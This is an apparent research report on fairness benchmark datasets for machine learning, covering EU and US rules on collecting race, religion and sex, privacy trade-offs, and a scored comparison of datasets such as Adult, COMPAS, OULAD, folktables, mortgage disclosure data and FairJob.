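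The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and put a broader version in a new Article 4a when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The permission now also covers companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, as well as the providers and users of other AI systems and models. The recitals, which give the reasons for the law, describe bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest. This ties the new article to the corresponding exception in the GDPR.

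Six conditions apply to everyone who uses Article 4a:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough for the purpose.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
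- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The fourth and fifth conditions matter most for benchmarks. A bank could use Article 4a to find out whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority, but it could not publish the records it used and would eventually have to delete them. The new rule should therefore lead to more private audits but no shared datasets. A European benchmark that includes ethnicity or religion would still need consent, the research exception, or anonymisation good enough that the records no longer count as personal data.

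The omnibus also delayed the requirement to examine high-risk systems' data for bias, which the permission was supposed to support. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals, providers should be able to use the permission before these dates to prepare.

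### US rules on lending

US law may require lenders to record a sensitive attribute for one kind of loan and forbid them to ask about it for another. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the regulation, summarized it as prohibiting lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex except in certain circumstances (CFPB, 2017). Home loans are the main exception. The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.5* explains that lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally have to collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex.

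A second exception is for small businesses. Congress decided in 2010 that lenders should collect data on their applications, including the race, ethnicity and sex of the owners, but lenders still don't have to comply. A rule of May 2026 set the CFPB's compliance date at 1 January 2028 and narrowed the data. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule excluded agricultural loans, merchant cash advances and small transactions, dropped the detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity, and removed the price of the loan and the reasons for denial. A benchmark built from these records could compare approval rates between broad groups, but not the prices they paid for loans.

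The table summarizes the rules as of December 2026. It leaves out narrower exceptions, such as the one that lets US lenders ask applicants about sensitive attributes to test their own compliance.

| Setting | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, any sector | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Ordinary data protection rules |
| US home loans | Lenders must collect it | Lenders may not ask | Lenders must collect it |
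| US small-business loans | Covered lenders must collect broad categories from 2028 | Lenders may not ask | Covered lenders must collect it from 2028 |
| Other US consumer credit | Lenders may not ask | Lenders may not ask | Lenders may not ask |

The religion column helps explain why Simson, Fabris and Kern found no dataset with that attribute. Even the mortgage law, which is meant partly to expose discrimination, does not include it. The last row explains why there is so little public data with race or sex for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, where lenders use automated scoring heavily.

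The ban on asking about sensitive attributes is meant to make it harder for a loan officer, for example, to discriminate by religion. It made more sense when people, rather than models, decided most applications. As the loan table at the start showed, a model can reproduce a gap between men and women from income alone, and nobody can detect that gap if the dataset does not record sex.

### The case for privacy

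Records of sensitive attributes can be used to do people serious harm. Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, and the Nazi occupiers used them to find and deport Jews, although the officials who designed the registers had no such purpose. Someone who tells a bank their religion for an audit today is likewise trusting everyone who might control the file later.

In January 2026, while the omnibus was still a proposal, European data protection authorities made a more moderate version of this argument. They recommended that organizations process sensitive data to correct bias only where strictly necessary, within a clearly limited scope and with robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. According to Mondaq, they supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply but warned against weakening protection of fundamental rights. The final law addresses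 much of this concern because it requires strict necessity and applies the same six conditions to everyone it newly covers.

Privacy is harder to protect in an open benchmark than in an internal audit. A company can restrict access to its own records and delete them, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. COMPAS is an extreme example because it includes names alongside criminal histories, but removing names may not be enough to protect the people in a dataset.

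Suppose a dataset describes 10,000 borrowers in one city. Two sexes, 50 ages and five ethnic groups make 500 combinations, so on average 20 borrowers share each one. Adding ten religions and a yes-or-no column for disability makes 10,000 combinations, or one borrower for each on average. An employer or neighbour who knew these facts about someone could often find that person's row and read the rest, including whether they repaid the loan.

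Members of the majority would share their combination of sensitive attributes with many others, but a disabled woman from a small religious minority might be the only one in the dataset. So the people a fairness benchmark most needs to include are also the easiest to identify.

Publishers can reduce the risk by blurring the data, though this makes the data less accurate. The Census Bureau capped capital gains in Adult at $99,999 for this reason. Merging small ethnic groups also protects their members, so there is a good reason for some of the merging that Simson, Fabris and Kern criticize. A publisher could instead keep the detailed data on a secure server and let approved researchers run their code there. This would protect people better, but fewer researchers could use the benchmark or check one another's results.

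The case for collecting race or religion seems fairly strong for an internal audit with controls like those in Article 4a, because the people at risk of discrimination benefit directly and few others see the data. The privacy objection is much stronger when anyone can download the dataset, and it probably justifies leaving out some attributes.

### Why firms may prefer not to know

Firms also have incentives not to collect sensitive data, which Simson and colleagues describe as well documented. A company that measures a gap has to spend money to close it or keep a record of having known about it. In a US lawsuit, the other side can demand relevant documents, which may include the company's own audit. A company that never recorded race has no such audit to hand over, and it can also argue that it treats everyone alike because it doesn't know anyone's race.

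Regulation B is meant to weaken this incentive by letting lenders withhold the results of certain voluntary self-tests from regulators and opposing parties, provided that they correct any likely violation. But the protection does not cover analysis of ordinary loan files, which is what most fairness research involves.

Whether a measured gap between groups exposes a lender to liability depends on the law. Under disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if it intended no harm. A statistical gap was central evidence in such cases. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for this kind of liability (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The agency had already stopped looking for disparate impact. According to Venable's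 *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, it told Congress in the spring that it was seeking direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

The rule may not last. On 29 October, the civil rights organization National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). According to Law360, this was the second suit against the rule.

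The change's effect on record-keeping is hard to predict. Lenders now have less to fear from finding a gap, which might make them more willing to look for one. But they also have less reason to look, because they no longer need to show a federal regulator that their rules have no unjustified effect on minorities. The second effect seems likely to be larger, since measuring a gap costs money and now brings little legal benefit. Lenders in states whose laws still recognize disparate impact face the old incentives.

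A legal duty to record the attribute avoids much of this problem. When every mortgage lender has to report race and sex, a lender that has the data looks no more suspicious than its competitors, and none of them can gain by not collecting it. Article 4a has no such effect on most of the organizations it newly covers, because it permits them to look for bias but explicitly does not require them to.

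## How many public datasets meet all four requirements?

Privacy, law and cost limit which records anyone publishes. Several research groups have surveyed the public datasets, and one survey gives enough detail to score each of its 15 datasets against the four requirements. At moderately strict cut-offs, none clearly meets all four, though one might.

### Which datasets do fairness researchers use?

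Fabris and colleagues made the widest search. For the period from 2014 to June 2021, they took every paper from seven large conferences on machine learning, data mining, computer vision and AI ethics, along with papers from fairness workshops. They kept papers whose titles contained a string such as "fair", "bias" or "equal", then removed by hand those that used the word in another sense, which left 558 papers.

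They then documented every dataset that a paper examined in depth or used to train or test a model. They left out datasets about which they could find almost no information, and simulations with no connection to a real process unless more than one paper used them. The final list has 226 datasets. More than 100 of these appear in only one paper, and only nine appear in ten or more.

| Dataset | What each record describes | Papers using it, of 558 |
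|---|---|---|
| Adult | A respondent to a US survey | 118 |
| COMPAS | A defendant in Florida | 81 |
| German Credit | A borrower at a German bank | 35 |
| Communities and Crime | A US community | 26 |
| Bank Marketing | A client of a Portuguese bank | 19 |
| Law School | A US law student | 17 |
| CelebA | A photograph of a face | 16 |
| MovieLens | A film rating | 14 |
| Credit card clients | A cardholder in Taiwan | 11 |

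The 226 datasets include photographs, text and social networks, so anyone who wants a table of people and outcomes has fewer to choose from. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) searched the same list for tabular datasets that papers had used for fair classification, and found 37.

### Scoring fifteen datasets

Le Quy and colleagues searched Google Scholar for public tabular datasets that at least three fairness papers had used. Their table gives the size, collection period, label and sensitive attributes of each one. It has 15 rows, including two versions each of COMPAS and a dataset on Portuguese school students, and covers all seven tabular datasets listed above.

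The scores below use these cut-offs:

- The dataset has at least 10,000 rows after cleaning. In the example used earlier to discuss sample size, that many rows gave a 95% interval of about ±4 points for the true positive rate gap.
- Collection continued after 2010.
- An institution could use a prediction of the label in a decision about the person.
- The dataset records sex or race.

The first and third cut-offs are lenient. A dataset can pass the first with an unrepresentative sample, and COMPAS passes the third even though arrests are a poor proxy for offences.

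| Dataset | Rows | Collected | Label | Falls short on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 1994 | Income above $50,000 | Recency, task |
| KDD Census-Income | 284,556 | 1994–95 | Income above $50,000 | Recency, task |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 1973–75 | Good or bad credit risk | Size, recency, attributes |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | 2001 | High-level occupation | Recency, task |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 2008–13 | Client opens a term deposit | Attributes |
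| Credit card clients | 30,000 | 2005 | Default next month | Recency |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 2013–14 | Rearrest within two years | Size |
| COMPAS, violent offences | 4,020 | 2013–14 | Violent rearrest within two years | Size |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 1990–95 | Rate of violent crime | All four |
| Diabetes | 45,715 | 1999–2008 | Readmission within 30 days | Recency |
| Ricci | 118 | 2003 | Promotion in a fire department | Size, recency |
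| Students, mathematics | 395 | 2005–06 | Final grade | Size, recency, perhaps task |
| Students, Portuguese | 649 | 2005–06 | Final grade | Size, recency, perhaps task |
| OULAD | 21,562 | 2013–14 | Result of a university course | Perhaps task |
| Law School | 20,798 | 1991 | Passing the bar exam | Recency, perhaps task |

Eleven of the 15 datasets fail on recency, seven on size, four clearly on the task and three on sensitive attributes. Three entries differ from the original table. Le Quy and colleagues list sex as an attribute of German Credit, but nobody can reliably recover it. They give 649 rows for the mathematics students, but their description of the dataset gives 395. They date Communities and Crime to 1995, which is correct for the crime figures, but the census data are from 1990.

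Communities and Crime fails all four requirements because its rows describe US communities instead of people. Researchers usually call a community "black" if its score for the share of African-American residents exceeds 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. By that rule, 115 of the 122 communities with high crime rates are black. This is little help in judging how a model would treat any individual.

Ricci meets the task requirement because a promotion is a real decision, but the exam score fully determines the label. The fire department combined a written and an oral exam into one score, and everyone with at least 70 counts as promoted, so a model that learns this rule makes no mistakes.

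### The near misses

Five datasets fail on exactly one requirement. Bank Marketing comes from the telephone campaigns of a Portuguese bank and records age and marital status, but neither sex nor race. Its task is also weaker than it looks, because the bank is deciding whom to call, and few clients would feel wronged if it didn't call them. A realistic model would also have to ignore the length of the last call, one of the best predictors in the file, because the bank can't know it before calling. About 48% of clients who talked for more than ten minutes opened a deposit, compared with 1.5% of those who talked for less than two.

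The credit card data fail only because they are too old. They describe 30,000 clients in Taiwan in October 2005, and the label is whether a client defaulted the next month. A lender could use a prediction of default to set credit limits. The default rates are fairly close, at 24.2% for men and 20.8% for women.

Diabetes also fails only because its data are old, but the usual way of cleaning it damages the task. The original file has 101,766 records from 130 US hospitals. Le Quy and colleagues remove the 54,864 with no recorded readmission, which leaves only patients who came back. The task becomes predicting whether they came back within 30 days or later. A hospital about to discharge a patient doesn't know whether that patient will ever return, so it would have no use for this prediction. Removing those records also raises the base rate from about 11% to 24%. Keeping them makes the task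 more realistic.

The two COMPAS files fail the size requirement. In the larger one, 45% of defendants have a positive label. If that rate applied equally to Black and white defendants, a 30% test set would contain about 430 Black and 290 white defendants with positive labels. With true positive rates near 0.8, the 95% interval for the gap between the two groups' rates would be about ±6 percentage points. That precision is enough to detect a large disparity but often not enough to compare two interventions.

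The number of rows is a crude measure of size, as the next table shows, assuming a 30% test set and a true positive rate of 0.8 for both sexes.

| Dataset | Rows | Positive test cases, women | Positive test cases, men | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Census-Income | 284,556 | 1,113 | 4,107 | ±2.6 |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | 2,970 | 5,658 | ±1.8 |
| Diabetes | 45,715 | 1,804 | 1,487 | ±2.7 |
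| Credit card clients | 30,000 | 1,130 | 863 | ±3.5 |

The Dutch census gives a more precise result than KDD Census-Income with about a fifth of the rows, because 32.7% of its women have high-level occupations, while only 2.5% of the women in KDD Census-Income have high incomes. Surveys rarely report the number of positive cases in the smaller group, so the cut-off here is based on the number of rows instead.

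### Does a course result count as a decision?

OULAD, the Open University Learning Analytics dataset, is the only one of the 15 that might meet all four cut-offs. It describes students on seven courses at a British distance-learning university in 2013 and 2014, and the usual label is whether a student passed. It records gender, age band, declared disability and how deprived the student's home area was, but not race.

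The label arguably counts because a university could use predicted results to decide which students to offer extra teaching. This use is more plausible than any use of Adult because the data come from the university's own analytics project. Passing is also clearly good for the student.

On the other hand, no university would award a pass because a model predicted one. If the real decision is whom to help, the students who benefit are those predicted to fail. A method that predicts passes for equal shares of men and women also gives help to equal shares of them. But the true positive rate gap is no longer the right measure, because it covers only students who would pass, and what matters now is how many of those who would fail are found by the model.

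Cleaning the data creates a further problem. Following common practice, Le Quy and colleagues remove students who withdrew from their course and rows with missing values, which leaves 21,562 of the original 32,593 rows. Only 1,111 rows have missing values, so at least 9,900 students, about 30%, must have withdrawn. They are probably among the students a university would most want to find early. If women withdraw more often than men for reasons unrelated to ability, the remaining data will also distort the difference between them.

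OULAD seems acceptable if a researcher treats withdrawal as a bad outcome and describes the task as choosing whom to support, but in its usual form it falls somewhat short of the requirements.

### What happens when the cut-offs move?

The next table changes one cut-off at a time, except in the row that loosens three together. The last two columns show how many datasets meet all four requirements, one with course and exam results counted as decisions and the other without.

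| Change to the cut-offs | Results do not count | Results count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 (OULAD) |
| 5,000 rows instead of 10,000 | 1 (adds COMPAS) | 2 |
| 1,000 rows | 2 (adds both COMPAS files) | 3 |
| Collection continued after 2000 | 2 (adds credit card clients and Diabetes) | 3 |
| Any sensitive attribute | 1 (adds Bank Marketing) | 2 |
| 1,000 rows, after 2000 and any sensitive attribute | 5 | 6 |
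| Race required | 0 | 0 |
| Collection continued after 2015 | 0 | 0 |

Jesus and colleagues wrote that none of the twelve less popular datasets in this table meets all their conditions, but they gave no cut-offs. The scores support that conclusion as long as course results do not count. However, accepting data from after 2000 would by itself let in two of the twelve. They also set more conditions than the four used here. One was a high-impact domain, which would probably rule out Bank Marketing whatever the other cut-offs.

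The conclusion about recency is much firmer. The newest records in the table date from 2014, so none of the datasets includes data from the past ten years.

### The search for a European benchmark

Legast and colleagues ran their European search in early 2024, using a search engine built on the survey by Fabris and colleagues. The search narrowed as follows.

| Condition | Datasets left |
|---|---|
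| In the search engine | Over 200 |
| Tabular, with an outcome that is good or bad for the person | 22 |
| From Europe | 3 |
| Collected in this century | 2 |
| Openly accessible | 1 |

Of the 22 datasets left after the first filter, 14 came from the United States and none came from Africa or Oceania. (The counts by location add up to 23, so Legast and colleagues may have counted one twice.) The last step removed the Dutch census because researchers need approval to get it from the archive that holds it. However, anyone can download the GitHub copy that Le Quy and colleagues link to.

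The only dataset left was the Portuguese student data. Legast and colleagues used the version for the subject of Portuguese, which has 649 rows. Without any intervention, they found almost no difference between girls and boys in predicted passes or true positive rates, though the equalized odds measure showed a somewhat larger gap. A dataset with almost no gap is poorly suited to testing fairness interventions.

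However, the dataset has only 383 girls and 266 boys, too few to rule out a real gap between them. Even if every student were used once as a test case and a model predicted that 85% of each group would pass, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±5.6 percentage points.

Students aged 18 or over receive fewer positive predictions than younger ones. But Legast and colleagues doubt that age deserves protection here, because older students have usually failed a year before, which most people would accept as a reason to expect a lower grade. The task is also rather easy, because the previous term's grade correlates above 0.9 with the final grade.

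The search probably missed at least one candidate, OULAD, which seems to meet every condition that Legast and colleagues set. It is European, tabular and openly available, its data were about ten years old at the time, and the outcome, passing a course, is good for the student. It also has more than 30 times as many rows as the dataset they found. Fabris and colleagues do not mention OULAD among their education datasets, so it was probably not in the search engine. The result is good evidence that European benchmarks are scarce, but not that only one exists.

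### A larger collection, mostly from the same sources

Simson and colleagues released FairGround, the most recent of these inventories, in 2025. It contains 44 tabular datasets, with software that downloads each one and prepares it in a standard way. The datasets range from 118 to more than 3.2 million rows. Economics and law are the most common domains.

Simson and colleagues reach 44 by counting each version of a dataset separately. This distinction matters because "Bank Marketing", for example, is four files with between 4,119 and 45,211 rows, and two papers that report results on it may have used different ones. But versions of one dataset add little variety, and the collection includes four versions of Bank Marketing, four of German Credit, three of COMPAS and ten files from the census tasks of Ding and colleagues. Counting each source once leaves 22, of which three are synthetic.

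Simson and colleagues report that nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States, but if we count each source only once, just over half of the collections of real records (ten of 19) are purely American. The rest come mostly from Europe, with one each from Taiwan and Turkey. When Simson and colleagues tried to build a set in which no two datasets shared a country, they found only ten, one of them synthetic.

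FairGround adds some stronger candidates to the 15 scored above. The best is the US mortgage data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. FairGround's version has two million rows, and the data is still being collected. It records applicants' sex and race, and it describes a real decision, whether the lender approved the loan. It therefore passes all four cut-offs. Its main weakness is that it does not show whether anyone repaid, so a model trained on it learns to copy lenders' decisions.

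The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey is a less certain case. FairGround has three files from it, each with more than 15,000 people and data from 2015 or 2016. They meet the requirements for size, recency and attributes. The label is how much health care a person used, which a health service might use to choose patients for extra support. But people who need care and can't get it would count as low users, so the label may be a poor measure of need.

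### Are researchers still using the same three?

*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (December 2025) gives the most recent count. Its search, last updated in September 2025, began with 1,722 papers and ended with 95 relevant studies.

| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues, 558 papers to mid-2021 | *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, 95 studies to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 21% | 51% |
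| COMPAS | 15% | 32% |
| German Credit | 6% | 39% |
| Bank Marketing | 3% | 28% |
| Credit card clients | 2% | 19% |

The later count shows that researchers still use the three datasets despite criticism. German Credit is now the second most common dataset in software fairness, several years after Ulrike Grömping published the corrected coding. The higher shares in the last column do not prove that reliance on these datasets has grown, because software fairness is a narrower field that works mostly with tables, whereas the earlier survey also covers papers on images, text and pure theory. The later count also includes some older studies.

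Two papers from 2026 continue the pattern. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) tests a new intervention on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and the medical expenditure survey, and describes all five as widely adopted. It treats sex as a sensitive attribute in German Credit, so at least one of its eight single-attribute comparisons uses a column that mixes men and women. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* replaces German Credit with the Taiwanese credit card data but keeps Adult and COMPAS. Two papers are not enough to show how common the practice is across the field in 2026.

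Fabris and colleagues attribute the continued use of these datasets to their early fame. Influential papers used them first, which gave later researchers an incentive to use them too and made them still more established. Convenience probably matters as well. According to Simson and colleagues, the fairness toolkit AIF360 comes with eight datasets and Fairlearn with six. A researcher can load one of those in a minute, while a less familiar dataset may take days to understand and clean.

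### What can these surveys not see?

Legast and colleagues searched a database that grew out of the work of Fabris and colleagues, and FairGround began with the same list, so the three surveys are not fully independent. If the original search missed a dataset, the later ones probably missed it too, as seems to have happened with OULAD. Finding the same shortage in all three surveys is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in three separate searches would be.

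All of them also favour older data. Le Quy and colleagues require a dataset to have been used in three fairness papers, which takes a new dataset some years. The search by Fabris and colleagues stopped in June 2021. In 2025, Simson and colleagues added only one source to that list, the census tasks, which also date from 2021. The scored table therefore shows what researchers were using around 2021, and datasets released since then could be better.

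Restricted data are the largest gap. Le Quy and colleagues excluded anything outside public repositories, and Simson and colleagues dropped 11 datasets that were not public or had restricted access. Fabris and colleagues included private data, which they say is one reason so many datasets appear in only one paper. Their list includes child welfare records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which concern decisions at least as serious as bail. Hospitals, lenders and public agencies probably hold many datasets that are large, recent and tied to real decisions. Some of these would meet all four requirements, but only for the few researchers with permission to use them.

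Surveys can also miss a public dataset because no fairness researcher has tried it. Every survey here started from fairness papers or from a list based on them. Statistical offices and health agencies publish many files that record sex or race, often for purposes unrelated to machine learning. Someone would have to search the agencies' own archives to find them.

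## Do newer datasets of real records do better?

Some fairness researchers have built datasets from a statistical agency's own files. In 2021, Ding and colleagues turned the American Community Survey into five prediction tasks and released them in a Python package called folktables. Other datasets use records from mortgage lenders, an advertising company and the Wisconsin courts. These datasets are clearly larger than the old ones and mostly more recent, but their prediction targets are much less of an improvement.

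### The census tasks

Each folktables task uses one survey answer as the label and keeps only the people for whom the question makes sense. The last two columns compare gradient boosted trees with a model that predicts the same label for everyone.

| Predict whether a person... | People included | Rows, 2018 | Same answer for everyone | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has an income above $50,000 | Over 16, working, income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
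| has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| lived at the same address a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| has a job | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| commutes for more than 20 minutes | Employed, over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Every task includes age, race and sex. Researchers can load each task for any of the 50 states or Puerto Rico and for any year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task.

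The tasks differ a lot in how much a model can learn. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups, so a researcher could use one to reach perfect demographic parity and equal error rates. This would lower accuracy by 2.1 points on the address task and 21.8 points on the employment task. Averaging results over all five tasks could therefore understate how much fairness reduces accuracy on the tasks where predictions are useful.

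The national files are large enough for almost any comparison between groups, but the state files may not be. The income task has about 33,000 rows per state on average. If 5% of those rows are for Black people, and a quarter of those people have high incomes, a 30% test set would contain about 124 positive cases for that group. With true positive rates like those in the national data, the 95% interval for the gap between Black and white people's rates would be about ±9 percentage points.

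Separate data for each state also lets researchers study where to apply an intervention. Ding and colleagues compared one national income model with a separate model for each state and used post-processing to bring both close to demographic parity.

| | One national model | Separate state models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the intervention | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| Accuracy after the intervention | 79.2% | 80.2% |
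| Cost of the intervention | 2.5 points | 2.6 points |

The state-by-state approach ends up more accurate, but only because the state models were more accurate to begin with. Enforcing parity reduces accuracy by about the same amount in either approach.

### Do the census tasks match a decision?

Newer datasets of real records mostly do no better, because many of their tasks involve predicting things that institutions have little reason to predict. A city planning a bus route might want to know how many people have long commutes, but it would count them instead of predicting whether each resident has one. An institution that needs to know whether someone has a job can usually ask.

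The insurance task comes closer, because a state could use predictions to find people who are missing out on public coverage. But the label groups people who have private insurance with people who have none, and the state would want to contact only the uninsured.

Ding and colleagues offer the tasks for studying algorithms, such as comparing methods, which they distinguish from studying inequality in work or housing. This limit is reasonable, but papers that use the data still tend to invent a decision. For example, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) explains its method with a bank that predicts whether a client earns more than $50,000. A bank might want to estimate income, but it would use the estimate to decide something else, such as a credit limit.

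Kenfack and colleagues evaluate their method on 120 census tasks, made by combining the five prediction problems with three sensitive attributes and eight states. All 120 come from one year of one survey, and the same person can appear in the tasks on income, employment and commuting, so the tasks are less varied than they sound. The 12 further tasks they build from six other benchmarks are probably a better check on whether the method works elsewhere.

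Users can also build new tasks in folktables, which seems to be its most underrated feature. They choose the survey question to predict, a rule that turns the answers into yes or no, the features, the people to include, and the sensitive attribute. Changing the income threshold from $50,000 to $25,000 only requires changing the rule.

Suppose a state health agency wants to contact low-income adults who have no health insurance. A researcher could make "has no insurance" the label, keep people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, and choose disability, which the survey also covers, as the sensitive attribute. The task would then correspond to the agency's decision about whom to contact, and it would show whether the outreach misses disabled people. It would still be somewhat artificial, because the agency would need the same information about the people it might contact and doesn't have their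 survey answers.

### Which survey years can researchers use?

The paper covers 2014 to 2018. DataResponsibly's *ACSIncomeDataset*, the documentation of a toolkit that builds on folktables, lists the same five years as available. Researchers can add later years of the survey, as *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* did with records up to 2021, but they should first check that the questions and answer codes the task uses have not changed.

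Many researchers will probably keep using the 2018 data, so a dataset that could be updated every year may end up as fixed as Adult. The toolkit Fairlearn presents the income task as an improvement on Adult partly because its data are from 2018, and Kenfack and colleagues still used the 2018 data in 2026.

Another limitation is that all the data come from the United States. Ding and colleagues call this limitation obvious and say the field still lacks datasets from other countries.

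### Mortgage applications

The records that US lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act do contain a real lending decision, along with the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. According to the CFPB, the law requires most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to report every year and to make the data public.

FFIEC (2026), a council of US financial regulators, has published the records for 2025 from 4,782 institutions. The newest records in the fifteen datasets scored earlier are eleven years older. FFIEC offers a fixed snapshot, taken on 1 June 2026, and a "dynamic" file. A benchmark should use the snapshot so that other researchers can run their methods on the same rows.

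Researchers need to do some cleaning before they use the file to study lending decisions. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), lenders report the loans they make, the loans they buy from others, and applications that did not lead to a loan. If a lender approves 70 of 100 applicants and sells 20 of the loans to another institution that also reports, the file contains 120 records. A researcher who treats the purchased loans as approvals would calculate an approval rate of 90/120, or 75%, when the lender approved 70%.

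Withdrawn applications are harder to deal with. Some applicants withdraw because they found a better loan and others because they expect a refusal, so counting all withdrawals as denials would be wrong. Dropping these applications could also distort a comparison between groups, if one group withdraws more often because it expects to be refused.

### What the public mortgage data leave out

The CFPB removes some columns before publication to protect the privacy of applicants and borrowers. Its guidance in the Federal Register (2019) excludes the credit scores that the lender relied on, the loan identifier, the property's address, and the dates of the application and the decision.

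The credit score is the most serious loss. In an invented example, two lenders each get applications from group A, in which 80% of people have high scores. Each lender approves 90% of those with high scores and 50% of those with low scores, so each approves 82% of group A. The lenders differ only in group B.

| Group B | Lender 1 | Lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high scores | 50% | 80% |
| Approved, high scores | 90% | 75% |
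| Approved, low scores | 50% | 50% |
| Approved overall | 70% | 70% |

Lender 1 treats people with the same score alike. Lender 2 rejects more high-scoring members of group B. In the public data, both have a 12-point gap in approval rates, and a researcher cannot tell which lender is which unless they can infer the scores from the other columns.

The data also lack repayment outcomes, which are difficult to add from another source because the records have no loan identifier or address. If a fairness intervention approves 100 people whom the lenders refused, the benchmark counts 100 errors, even if all 100 would have repaid. The student data with two labels showed that the usual test could favour the wrong method in this kind of situation.

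Removing the dates matters less, because researchers can still train a model on one year and test it on the next. However, they cannot see changes within a year, for instance after a sudden rise in interest rates.

I would still rank these data above COMPAS or the census tasks for research on how lenders decide, but they are much weaker evidence on who ought to get a loan.

### Could the mortgage data shrink?

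The dataset exists because of a reporting rule, so changing the rule could change the benchmark. So far the changes have been small. CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C) Adjustment to Asset-Size Exemption Threshold* (2026) raised the reporting threshold for banks, savings associations and credit unions from $58 million to $59 million in assets, a routine adjustment for inflation.

A larger change is possible. The executive order *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), which President Trump signed on 13 March, directs the CFPB to consider raising the exemption threshold for "smaller banks" (those with less than $100 billion in assets), but does not name a new threshold. It also directs the agency to consider excluding inquiries and to ensure that published data protect privacy, which could mean fewer public columns. The order does not itself amend any statute or regulation,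 as the law blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes.

A much higher threshold would probably still leave millions of records, but the sample could become less realistic. The order links the burdens on community banks to reduced credit for rural households and those with low and moderate incomes. If small banks serve more of these borrowers than large banks do, exempting them would remove many of the applicants a fairness benchmark most needs.

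### Job advertisements

FairJob comes from Criteo, a French company that uses people's browsing to choose which advertisements to show them. Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone (2024), in *Fair Job*, describe it as 1,072,226 records from a five-month job campaign, collected in 2024. Each row is one job advertisement shown to one user, and the label is whether the user clicked on it. Another column marks senior positions, which the company identified from words such as "president" in the job title.

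The decision is real, because Criteo has to choose which jobs to show each person. A click is a weaker label, because it records interest at one moment and people may not click on senior jobs they assume are out of reach. Partly for this reason, Vladimirova and colleagues measure demographic parity on senior jobs and avoid comparing true positive rates, which they think would preserve existing bias.

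The dataset gives less precise estimates than one would expect from a million rows, because only 7,489 of them, or 0.7%, have a click. A 30% test set would contain about 1,170 clicks by users labelled as women and 1,070 by users labelled as men. If the true positive rate were 0.8, the interval for the gap between the two groups would be about ±3.3 points, close to that for the Taiwanese credit card data, which has 30,000 rows. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the million rows describe only 30,361 users, and one user's clicks are likely to resemble each other. Researchers should also keep all of a user's rows together, in either the training data or the test data.

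### How Criteo guessed gender

Criteo did not have its users' gender, so it built a proxy from their shopping. It first assigned a gender to about 40% of products, using information from the client or the product's category. It then gave each user the gender of most of the products they had interacted with. A man who mainly browsed women's clothes for his wife would therefore be labelled a woman.

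Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify how often the proxy is right, so every gap in the data is hard to interpret. In their data, senior positions made up 64.3% of the advertisements shown to users labelled as women and 68.8% of those shown to users labelled as men, a gap of 4.5 points. If 80% of the people in each labelled group really had that gender, and the labelling errors were unrelated to the advertisements, the true gap would be about 7.5 points. If only 60% did, it would be about 22 points.

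The proxy's errors may well be related to which advertisements people see, because Criteo's choice of advertisements and the proxy are both based on browsing. A woman whose shopping looks typically male might be labelled "man" and also see the job advertisements that men usually see. The dataset could then show how the system treats people with different shopping habits more accurately than how it treats women and men.

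### What did the FairJob experiments find?

Vladimirova and colleagues trained boosted trees with and without the gender proxy as a feature, and compared them with a dummy model that ignores all the features. The parity gap below is the difference between men and women in the average predicted chance of a click on a senior job. Utility is higher when a model ranks the advertisements that people clicked above the others on the same banner. The weighted version counts clicks by users labelled as women more heavily, because the campaign reached too few of them.

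| Model | Parity gap | Utility | Weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | 0 | 0.01009 | 0.01245 |
| Boosted trees without the proxy | 0.00278 | 0.01017 | 0.01276 |
| Boosted trees with the proxy | 0.00323 | 0.01037 | 0.01236 |

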